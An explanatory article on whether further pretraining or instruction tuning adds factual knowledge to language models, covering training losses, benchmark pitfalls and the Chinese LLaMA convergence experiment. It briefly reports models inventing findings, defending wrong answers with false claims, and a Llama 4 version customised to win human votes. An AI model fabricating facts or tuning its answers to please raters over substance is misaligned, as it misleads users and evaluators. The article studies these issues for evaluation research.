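# Does more pretraining or instruction tuning add knowledge to a language model, or only improve its responses?

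## The question, and the two kinds of training it concerns

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of ordinary text, a stage called pretraining that is by far the longest. They may then train it further, either on more raw text (continued pretraining) or on example instructions paired with good answers (instruction tuning). Both usually make the model's answers read better. Researchers disagree about how much either adds to the model's knowledge, meaning the facts about the world that it can produce or recognise without documents or tools.

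A language model can write well and still get its facts badly wrong. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and compared the two. One test question was how "actor-critic" methods improve on REINFORCE, an older algorithm for training a system by reward. Both ChatGPT and the tuned model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the tuned model's was wrong throughout. The tuned model described REINFORCE as using a separate critic (a component that estimates how good a situation is) for each action, but the standard algorithm has no critic. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the tuned model's outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

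Much stronger systems still fail this way. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude to summarise a study he had co-written about poetry workshops. Claude wrote, in the confident tone of an abstract, that the study had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study did not look at memory at all.

### How a base model learns

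Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. Given some text, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine those probabilities. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one of the largest open models, with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active at a time.

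Training starts from more or less random parameters. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and the training program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for each token in the corpus. Nobody enters facts by hand, so if the finished model can name the capital of Australia, it is because storing the name helped it predict sentences about Australia.

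The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam sheet. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, introduce instruction tuning by noting that there is a limit to what one can expect from a model trained only to predict the next word.

Next-token training also teaches some things far more readily than others. Spelling follows patterns that appear throughout the training text, but a birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from the few sentences that state it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on a base model's error rate for such arbitrary facts, which is roughly the fraction of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers for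 at least roughly 20% of birthdays. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and each gave a plausible but wrong title.

The same asymmetry should hold for later training, because a small new corpus contains thousands of examples of tone and layout but perhaps only one or two statements of any particular fact.

### The two loss functions

Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For pretraining on a corpus $D$, where each text $x$ is a sequence of tokens $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ and $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, the loss is

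$$L_{\text{pretrain}}(\theta) = -\sum_{x \in D} \sum_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

Each token contributes minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Continued pretraining uses the same loss but starts from a trained model and feeds it new raw text, often in one language or domain.

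Instruction tuning uses pairs of an instruction $I$ and a desired response $Y$. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LLaMA Beyond English*, give its loss for one pair as

$$L_{\text{ins}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(Y \mid I)$$

This looks like a different kind of objective, but a response is also a sequence of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each given everything before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

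$$-\log p_\theta(Y \mid I) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid I, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

That is the pretraining loss, counted over the response only. In practice, developers join the instruction and response into one sequence and "mask" the instruction, leaving its tokens out of the loss. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describe two recent models trained this way.

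The parameter update has the same form in either case. With $\eta$ for the size of the step, the basic version is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Suppose a pretraining text contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and a tuning example asks for the capital of Australia and answers "Canberra". Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make "Canberra" more probable after "The capital of Australia is", and instruction tuning adjusts them to make it more probable after the question. Nothing in the mathematics of training prevents instruction tuning from storing facts as well as changing style.

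Masking does mean that a fact appearing only in the instruction has no term of its own in the loss, so the update does not directly train the model to produce it. The loss also counts every token of the answer equally, though in a 200-token answer perhaps five tokens carry the fact in question and the rest carry phrasing and layout.

A related quantity, perplexity, measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

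$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Zhao and colleagues used perplexity to measure the effect of continued pretraining on LLaMA, a Meta model trained mostly on English. After about half a billion tokens of Chinese, its perplexity fell from 10.2 to 5.2 on Chinese text but rose from 14.7 to 198.8 on English text. Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting, and the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) names it as the main risk of continued pretraining. Researchers usually guard against it by mixing some of the older kind of text into the new.

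### How much text, and how many parameters

If the mathematics is nearly the same, the amounts are not. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document every stage of a fully open model. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, provide a recent case of continued pretraining, in which they adapted Alibaba's Qwen models to German medicine. Their figures are typical:

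| Stage | Model | Amount of training data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens | *DeepSeek-V4* |
| Pretraining | Olmo 3 | up to 5.9 trillion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Pretraining | LLaMA | about 1.4 trillion tokens | Zhao and colleagues |
| Continued pretraining | Open Chinese LLaMA | 100 billion tokens | Zhao and colleagues |
| Continued pretraining | Qwen, adapted to German medicine | 9.5 billion tokens | Doll and colleagues |
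| Instruction tuning | LLaMA, tuned on Chinese instructions | 1,000 to 950,000 examples | Zhao and colleagues |
| Instruction tuning | Index SLM | fewer than 100,000 examples | *Index SLM Technical Report* |

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,575 billion pretraining tokens and 1.6 billion post-training tokens for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a ratio of nearly 2,900 to one. Post-training covers instruction tuning and the stages after it, such as reinforcement learning.

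Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gathers figures for SmolLM3, a small open model, that give a ratio of about 300 to one. Counting examples can also mislead, because examples have grown longer. The roughly 100,000 examples in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* average 45,000 tokens each, for a total of about 4.5 billion. That is nearly half the size of the German medical corpus, although masking excludes some of those tokens from the loss.

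The content of the stages has also started to overlap. Ettinger and colleagues ran a "midtraining" stage of 100 billion tokens between pretraining and post-training, and deliberately included instruction data in it. A current base model may therefore have been trained on many instructions before instruction tuning, which makes it harder to tell what it learned at each stage.

How much a training run can store presumably also depends on how many parameters it may change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

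$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with the rank $r$ far smaller than $d$ or $k$. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while its adapter at rank 8 has 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

Whether such a small correction is enough depends on the data. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets. When the data exceeded the adapter's capacity, LoRA learned less efficiently than full fine-tuning, but its loss did not stop at a fixed floor. One of the models Zhao and colleagues compared was Chinese LLaMA, which they say its developers trained with LoRA on 30 billion tokens of Chinese. If that model learned few new facts, the adapter's limited capacity may be part of the reason.

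### Four things that can improve

Suppose a doctor asks a model, in German, for a drug's maximum daily dose, and the model answers better after further training. At least four things could have changed.

The model may have become more fluent, with better grammar and the right clinical vocabulary. It may have become better at following instructions, so that it gives a dose in the form requested and then stops. It may have stored a fact, which means that its parameters now hold a dose they did not hold before. Or it may have gained access to a fact it already held. In that last case the pretraining text had stated the dose, and the base model could complete the original sentence but failed when a user put the question in other words. (Researchers often call the storing "encoding" and the producing "recall".)

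A model can become more fluent in a subject while gaining almost no facts about it. *MedLLM* (2026) describes a model of only 0.1 billion parameters that its developers trained further on medical text. Its perplexity on such text halved within 10,000 steps, but its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of four-option medical exam questions, reached only 27.9%, where guessing gives 25%. A model that small may lack room for the facts, so the result does not carry over directly to large models. It does show that falling perplexity on text about a subject is poor evidence that a model has learned facts about it.

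Storage and access are harder to separate, because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks a fact or fails to use it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) found cases in which a model had the information to reject a false claim but didn't use it because it had already committed to a wrong answer. On yes-or-no questions, ChatGPT and GPT-4 committed to an answer in the first token more than 95% of the time. When that answer was wrong, the explanation that followed often contained false statements that supported it. The same model was likely to identify such a statement as false when shown it alone in a new session.

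### Three positions

The dispute over convergence comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues. They took versions of LLaMA with very different amounts of extra Chinese pretraining, gave them all extensive instruction tuning, and found no significant differences in the quality of their responses. They hypothesized that all the models had mostly learned to write well, because tens of billions of tokens are too few to teach a model much more about the world. The three broad positions on what later training does would each explain this result differently.

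One view is that later training changes only style. Gudibande and colleagues come close to this view when they assess broad imitation of ChatGPT, arguing that one cannot expect tuning data a thousand times smaller than a pretraining corpus to close a gap in knowledge. The general form of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis, that knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and tuning mainly selects a format. If it is right, tuning should raise ratings of answers but not scores on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from its parameters alone. Convergence would then mean that the models had no more style to learn.

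Others hold that later training adds knowledge if developers do it suitably. For continued pretraining, this is close to the field's working assumption. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on adapting DeepSeek's models, states that continued pretraining determines what a model knows and instruction tuning controls how it responds. Adding knowledge is harder than this suggests. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a 70-billion-parameter model that recalled 62.7% of the facts in its new documents, a substantial share but too few to be reliable, even after its trainers had augmented the text in sophisticated ways.

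Instruction tuning may also add facts. When Gudibande and colleagues tuned models on about 6,000 synthetic questions and answers on Wikipedia topics, instead of on general conversation, accuracy on factual questions of that type rose sharply. If this position is right, a model should learn facts it cannot have seen before, and learn them better the more often the training text repeats them. If the models converged, that would suggest that the extra text rarely stated the tested facts, or that the ratings were too coarse to show what the models had gained.

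The remaining position is that later training mainly changes a model's access to knowledge it already has. This could explain the improvement on Wikipedia questions without any new knowledge, since LLaMA's pretraining data already included Wikipedia and the tuning may only have trained it to answer in the required form. Tuning should then also improve answers about facts that the tuning data never mentioned, as long as the base model had stored them. Models with nearly equal knowledge would reach similar scores once tuning had brought out most of it. Only under this position would that shared score mark the limit of their knowledge.

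## How tests can separate knowledge from fluency and instruction-following

Deciding between the three positions requires a score that rises when a model knows more but doesn't change when it only writes better, and none of the common tests quite provides one.

### Multiple-choice exams

The best-known test of knowledge is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from virology to US law. C-Eval uses the same format in Chinese. A program compares the model's choice with an answer key, so the length, tone and layout of the answer don't affect the score.

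Guessing earns 25% on such an exam, which makes raw percentages look better than they are. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, report chance-normalised accuracy instead:

$$\text{acc}_{\text{norm}} = \frac{\text{acc} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

Guessing now scores 0%, and answering every question correctly scores 100%. A raw score of 40% on four-option questions becomes 20%, as does 60% on two-option questions. The tiny medical model's 27.9% on four-option exam questions becomes just under 4%.

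The correction for guessing assumes that a model without the fact guesses at random, but the options often contain clues to the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models can often answer popular benchmark questions from the options alone. A model that gets better at using such clues will score higher even if it has learned no new facts.

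The answer keys also contain mistakes. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each subject, and estimated that 6.49% of the exam's questions are faulty. One econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that appears nowhere. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked had errors, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B moved from 16th place to first when they counted only the questions without errors. These errors matter less when comparing a model's scores on the same exam before and after training, because they affect both scores and will usually shrink a real gain slightly rather than create a false one. Scores on single subjects are riskier to rely on, and someone who trained a model on medical text would learn very little from its virology score.

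Contamination is a worse problem for before-and-after comparisons, because the new training text may contain the test questions and their answers. Gema and colleagues found a possible sign of contamination in law and formal logic, where some models matched the official answer key at least as often on faulty questions as on sound ones. This is hard to do without having memorised the key.

Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Su and colleagues searched 55 billion tokens of web text for 13-token sequences that also occurred in their test items. They found few, and most came from source pages such as WikiHow rather than from answer keys. A match spoils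 the test if the page prints the question with its answer, but not if the page only states the fact, since that is a legitimate place to learn it.

### Learning the format of the test

A model can also improve at multiple-choice exams in general, without having seen any of the questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this in 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU for the same amount of pretraining computation. The newer models may have gained more knowledge from that computation, or they may only have become better at taking multiple-choice exams.

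The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same set of about 100,000 practice questions from other multiple-choice exams. The gap fell to half a point. Older models gained the most, and some rose from chance to a respectable score. Newer models probably gained less because developers had started to put instruction data and question-and-answer templates into pretraining, so these models had already trained on similar material.

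Changing the scoring method gave the same answer. In "cloze" scoring, the model never sees a list of options. The tester calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored three tests both ways (ARC has school science questions, and HellaSwag tests common sense):

| Test | Gap with cloze scoring | Gap with multiple choice | Multiple-choice gap after identical practice |
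|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 points | about 7 points | 0.5 points |
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Each row compares the same models on the same questions, and only the way of asking changes. Tuning older models on practice questions also produced the gap. After one pass, they scored 8.6 points higher than untuned copies of themselves, and training both groups further on practice questions removed this advantage.

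After heavy practice, the amount of pretraining computation predicted models' MMLU scores even better than before, so the practice had not erased the real differences between models. We would expect this result if practice removed a source of noise but left the differences in knowledge.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. A researcher can apply this here by tuning the original model and the further-trained one on the same practice questions, then testing both. The practice questions must not contain the facts under test, or the tuning could teach the models those facts.

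### Closed-book questions

Another way to avoid the problems of multiple choice is to have the model produce the answer itself. Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, was long a standard test of this kind, but current models score too high on it to be usefully compared. In 2024, OpenAI released SimpleQA, a harder set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts.

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that SimpleQA had wrong answers, many near-identical questions and a heavy tilt toward certain topics, with 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. They cut the set to 1,000 questions, keeping the hardest where they had a choice. That is sensible for ranking the strongest models, but a small open model may get so few right that the test can't detect a modest gain.

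*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a closed-book test whose answers are all supported by Wikipedia, so each fact was probably in a model's pretraining data. This makes it a good test of whether tuning helps a model recall facts from pretraining, but a poor test of whether later training added new ones.

The treatment of "I don't know" also matters. SimpleQA grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and combines two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly, $P$, and the share of attempted questions answered correctly, $Q$. The final score is their harmonic mean:

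$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P + Q}$$

Take an invented case. A model attempts 100 questions and gets 30 right, so $P$ and $Q$ are both 30% and the score is 30%. After tuning, it declines 50 of the questions it used to get wrong and still gets the same 30 right. Now $P$ is 30%, $Q$ is 60% and the score is 40%. The model produces no fact that it did not produce before, yet its score has risen by ten points. (It has become more useful, and arguably it has learned something about its own limits, but that is a separate matter.)

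The same caution applies to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a 6,000-question test. Its index runs from −100 to 100, penalises wrong answers and rewards declining when unsure. The plain share of correct answers is a better measure of stored facts, preferably when the model is told to answer every question.

Style can affect even these grades, because a language model usually does the grading. Haas and colleagues had a model grade the same responses ten times and looked at those whose grades varied most. Many of these responses added information, gave an approximate number or hedged. In one, the response said that an astronomer classified three stars a minute, or 180 an hour, while the reference answer was 200 an hour. Since tuning changes how much a model elaborates and hedges, it can change the grades a little even when the facts stay the same.

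### Perplexity and instruction-following

Researchers like to track training runs with perplexity because it needs no grader and works on any base model. But it can fall sharply while a model learns few facts, as it did for the tiny medical model. It also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so researchers cannot directly compare perplexities between models that do this differently.

Researchers can measure knowledge more directly by comparing the probability a model gives the correct answer to a question with the probability it gives the wrong answer it rates most likely, rather than by scoring how well it predicts a whole passage. Better general fluency should raise both probabilities, so the margin between them mostly reflects whether the model knows the fact. Su and colleagues track this margin during pretraining. It can grow well before the model's top choice changes, so it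 may show partial learning that accuracy would miss.

Researchers can also measure instruction-following separately. IFEval contains prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. A model can meet a 400-word minimum with nonsense, and a base model that knows the subject can fail by exceeding a length limit. IFEval therefore doesn't measure knowledge, but it is helpful alongside a test that does. If a model's IFEval score jumps and its closed-book accuracy does not, the model has probably improved at following instructions.

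### Ratings of open-ended answers

Ratings come closest to measuring what users care about, but they are the hardest results to interpret because a person or model judge can choose between two answers without checking the facts in either.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked model judges for an overall verdict and separate marks on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. Averaged over four judges, the correlation with the overall verdict was 0.999 for style, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. Each judge gave all the marks, so a good general impression may have raised several of them together.

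Their other experiment avoids this difficulty. They took one model's answers, altered them in a single respect and had the judge score them again:

| Change to the answers | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| More repetitive, plainer wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects a whole answer and a factual error perhaps one sentence. Still, the researchers altered an important fact each time, for example by changing "always" to "never", and these errors lowered the model's score only about a fifth as much as brevity did. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji also had crowd workers, experts and models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found a worrying leniency toward factual errors.

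Ratings can even rise while knowledge falls. Feuer and colleagues tested models before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to give the kind of answer raters prefer. One model's judge score rose from 18.0 to 40.8, while its average on tests of world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. The other two models showed the same pattern, with smaller gains in judge score.

Length is the easiest part of style to study. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a model judge to compare answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and reports how often the tested model wins. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared a version of GPT-4 with its own ordinary answers. Its win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be as detailed as possible. Its parameters, and so its knowledge, were the same in both cases.

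They corrected for this with a regression. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

$$p = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{length}}}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a model's general strength, $\Delta_{\text{length}}$ for the difference in length between the two answers, $\sigma$ for the typical size of that difference, $\gamma_x$ for the difficulty of the instruction, and $\psi$ for how much that difficulty affects each model. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off, so each further hundred words matters less. After the equation was fitted to past verdicts, setting the length term to zero and recalculating the win rates shrank the range between concise and detailed answers to 41.9% to 51.6%.

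Human voters also tend to favor longer answers. On the public site Chatbot Arena, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added length, headings, bold text and lists to the regression behind the site's rankings. Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, followed by lists at 0.031. After controlling for these features, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

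In 2025 the operator, now called Arena, extended the method to emoji and tone. Very enthusiastic answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. An experimental version of Llama 4 was among the models that dropped after the correction. According to a statement from the site, quoted by Willison (2025), Meta had customised that version to appeal to human voters.

Length corrections can understate gains in knowledge. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found that length affects verdicts because longer answers often contain more information. If a model learns new facts and includes them, its answers will get longer, and a length correction will remove some of the credit it deserves. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may be correlated with real quality.

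*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five more recent judges and found that the order of the two answers, once a well-known source of bias, now makes almost no difference. Formatting still affects their choices. When shown the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two human annotators chose it 57% of the time, though on only 30 pairs. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references swayed both people and model judges.

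Two models that a judge rates equally may differ a good deal in what they know. A judge is much more reliable when it has a reference answer and only has to decide whether the response matches it. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* recommends this method over both multiple choice and judging without a reference answer.

### A protocol for separating the gains

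A study testing whether further training added facts should compare a model with its own earlier version. Models from different developers differ in size, data and practice on exam-style questions, and no later correction can fully separate the effects of these differences.

A comparison should also test both versions of the model "zero-shot", with no solved examples in the prompt, and "few-shot", with several before each question. A base model may fail a zero-shot question only because nothing in the prompt indicates that a short answer should follow. The examples show it the format without changing its parameters, so any improvement comes from what the model could already do.

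Few-shot prompting does not remove every effect of format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave each model five solved examples in their MMLU tests, and the 7-point gap between newer and older models still appeared. A careful study would also use cloze scoring, or train both versions on the same exam-style questions before testing them.

The choice of facts matters even more. Better access alone could raise accuracy on facts from the original pretraining data, so the main questions should concern facts that appear only in the new text. Recent events can serve, as can facts about people the researchers have made up. It helps to include a further set of questions about facts that neither text contains, since any gain there must come from better guessing:

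$$\text{facts added} \approx (\text{gain on new facts}) - (\text{gain on facts in neither text})$$

The study should then test each fact in more than one format, because recognising an answer among four options is easier than producing it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tests the same facts in completion, closed-book and multiple-choice formats. A model that improves only at recognition has learned something, but perhaps not enough to give the answer in conversation.

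Finally, small differences in scores need confidence intervals. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes one common method, the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times, recalculates the score each time, and measures how widely the results spread. Resampling questions shows how much the result depends on which questions the researchers happened to choose. It does not show how much the result would change if they trained the model again, so a claim about a training method needs several training runs. Su and colleagues note that their own intervals don't capture this variation, since each of their models comes from a single run.

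### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. A research team tunes a base model on instructions and tests it before and after on 1,000 four-option questions:

| Scoring | Before tuning | After tuning | Raw gain | Chance-normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 25% | 40% | 15 points | 20 points |
| Few-shot | 40% | 41% | 1 point | 1.3 points |

The untuned model already reached 40% when the prompt contained a few solved examples. Tuning taught the model the format those examples had shown, so it no longer needed them. Nearly all of the 15-point zero-shot gain therefore comes from learning the format, although the zero-shot row alone makes the model seem to have gone from knowing nothing to knowing a fair amount.

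The remaining 1-point gain may be due to chance. Suppose that, in the few-shot test, 55 of the 1,000 questions went from wrong to right and 45 from right to wrong. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{55 + 45}/1000$, or 1 point, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly −1 to +3 points.

A small average gain does not rule out real learning either. Suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 questions are about facts found only in the tuning data, and that the model went from 13 right to 23 right on these, with no net change on the rest. The overall gain is still one point. But accuracy on the new facts rose from 26% to 46%, or from about 1% to 28% after the correction for guessing, which would mean that the model had learned roughly a quarter of them. Fifty questions are too few to measure such a gain precisely, so the team would do better to write several hundred about the new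 facts and report those results separately.

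## The Chinese LLaMA experiment and its convergence result

The dispute over convergence grew out of the practical question of how cheaply developers can adapt an English-language model to another language. Zhao and colleagues started with Chinese, for which plenty of text, tests and adapted models already existed. LLaMA suited the purpose because its pretraining text contained little Chinese. The multilingual part of that text, Wikipedia, made up 4.5% of the total and covered only 20 languages, all written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet.

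### The design

Zhao and colleagues mostly compared models that other groups had already released, which saved them the cost of pretraining. One was Chinese LLaMA, which Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) describe in *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*. They enlarged LLaMA's vocabulary from 32,000 tokens to 49,953, then trained the model on 120 gigabytes of Chinese text with LoRA. Another was Open Chinese LLaMA, for which OpenLMLab updated all the parameters. Zhao and colleagues added three versions of their own, trained on much less Chinese text. All of these models have 7 billion parameters.

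| Model | Further pretraining | Trained by |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | none | – |
| LLaMA, three versions | about 5 million, 50 million and 500 million tokens | Zhao and colleagues |
| Chinese LLaMA | about 30 billion tokens | Cui and colleagues |
| Open Chinese LLaMA | 100 billion tokens, including some English and code | OpenLMLab |

They then tuned the models on 1,000, 5,000 or 950,000 examples from BELLE, a Chinese instruction dataset. They started from 1.5 million examples and removed duplicates and poor ones. This gives a grid of models that vary in the amount of extra pretraining and the amount of instruction tuning.

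They measured response quality with a benchmark that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built at the same university and described in *LLMEval* (2023). Twenty college students wrote its 453 tasks, which range from factual questions and mathematics to poetry and role-play. GPT-4 received each task with the model's response and a reference answer, and gave the response separate whole-number scores from 0 to 3 for accuracy, fluency, informativeness, logical coherence and harmlessness.

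The experiment measured knowledge separately, by accuracy on four sets of exams: C-Eval, MMLU, AGIEval and GAOKAO-Bench. AGIEval collects admission and professional exams in English and Chinese, and GAOKAO-Bench uses questions from China's college entrance exam.

### What they found

With only 1,000 instructions, extra pretraining made a large difference. The average over the five aspects rose from 1.224 with no extra Chinese to 1.285, 1.477 and 1.562 for the three small amounts, and to 2.108 for 100 billion tokens. With 950,000 instructions, nearly all of the difference disappeared:

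| Further pretraining | Average, 1,000 instructions | Average, 950,000 instructions | Accuracy, 1,000 instructions | Accuracy, 950,000 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.224 | 2.379 | 0.482 | 1.783 |
| 0.5 billion tokens | 1.562 | 2.399 | 0.735 | 1.812 |
| 30 billion tokens (Chinese LLaMA) | 1.244 | 2.406 | 0.509 | 1.808 |
| 100 billion tokens (Open Chinese LLaMA) | 2.108 | 2.464 | 1.406 | 1.890 |

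The gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 0.884 to 0.085. Chinese LLaMA is an exception to the pattern at 1,000 instructions, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to its enlarged vocabulary. Results changed little between 1,000 and 5,000 instructions. For instance, LLaMA's accuracy went from 0.482 to 0.450. The gap therefore narrowed somewhere between 5,000 and 950,000 instructions, a range with no measurements.

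On C-Eval, GAOKAO-Bench and AGIEval, the three main 7-billion-parameter models (LLaMA, Chinese LLaMA and Open Chinese LLaMA) scored about the same. LLaMA-13B and LLaMA2-7B, which had no extra Chinese pretraining, did better than Open Chinese LLaMA on C-Eval, MMLU and AGIEval. LLaMA-13B is nearly twice as large, and LLaMA2-7B is from Meta's successor to LLaMA, which had about 40% more pretraining data.

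Extra pretraining did change perplexity. It gradually improved on Chinese text and worsened on English text, and both changes were large by 500 million tokens. Perplexity was 8.7 on Chinese and 15.6 on English after 5 million tokens, and 6.6 on Chinese and 29.6 on English after 50 million. Open Chinese LLaMA, whose training mix included English, reached 3.9 on Chinese, while its English perplexity barely rose, to 15.0.

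The researchers also translated the benchmark into 13 other languages, including Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Vietnamese, and tuned LLaMA on either 1,000 or 65,000 instructions in each. The average score rose from 0.837 to 1.827, and accuracy from 0.124 to 1.074. They describe this as a similar trend, but they did no further pretraining in these languages. The results therefore confirm that instruction tuning alone can greatly improve response quality, but they don't test whether models with different amounts of pretraining converge.

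### The hypothesis

The hypothesis that tens of billions of tokens add little knowledge explains why the scores are similar after 950,000 instructions, but not by itself why they differ so much after 1,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that they differ because more pretraining on Chinese helps a model learn to follow Chinese instructions sooner.

Zhao and colleagues offer the exam scores as a check on the hypothesis, but the exams can only help check whether the extra pretraining added knowledge. They can't establish that a lack of knowledge kept the tuned models from scoring higher, because similar exam scores would be just as compatible with some other obstacle. Zhao and colleagues also didn't show that the scores had stopped rising, and two models can reach the same score while both are still improving.

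LLaMA seems to have connected languages to one another during pretraining, which is one piece of evidence in their favour. After training on 1,000 instructions, roughly 2% to 5% of responses switched language partway through and still made sense. For example, a Chinese answer about American healthcare switched to English mid-sentence and continued. If a model can draw on what it learned from English while answering in Chinese, learning to write Chinese could improve its answers without adding any new facts.

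### Does the scoring scale create the convergence?

Harmlessness is an odd score to include in an average meant to separate these models, because every model scored between 2.957 and 3 on it in the 1,000- and 950,000-instruction settings. Under the grading prompt, GPT-4 should give a missing response 0 for everything except harmlessness, so a model that never answered could still average 0.6. For comparison, LLaMA averaged 0.720 in Gujarati after 1,000 instructions.

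A constant harmlessness score that makes up a fifth of the average shrinks every gap by the same proportion. Without harmlessness, the gap between no extra pretraining and 100 billion tokens still falls by about 90%, from 1.101 after 1,000 instructions to 0.106 after 950,000, so harmlessness doesn't explain the convergence.

A ceiling more plausibly explains the convergence in fluency. After 950,000 instructions, the four models scored between 2.767 and 2.858, which left little room for improvement. But a ceiling doesn't explain the convergence in accuracy, where the gap closed almost as completely, from 0.924 to 0.107, even though no model reached 1.9 out of 3.

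The accuracy score is more reliable than most ratings by a model judge because GPT-4 had a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues found that human annotators gave scores almost 10% higher without a reference answer, presumably because they missed errors. But accuracy here covers arithmetic, translation and summaries as well as facts about the world, so a model can lose accuracy by miscounting or misreading a passage rather than by lacking knowledge.

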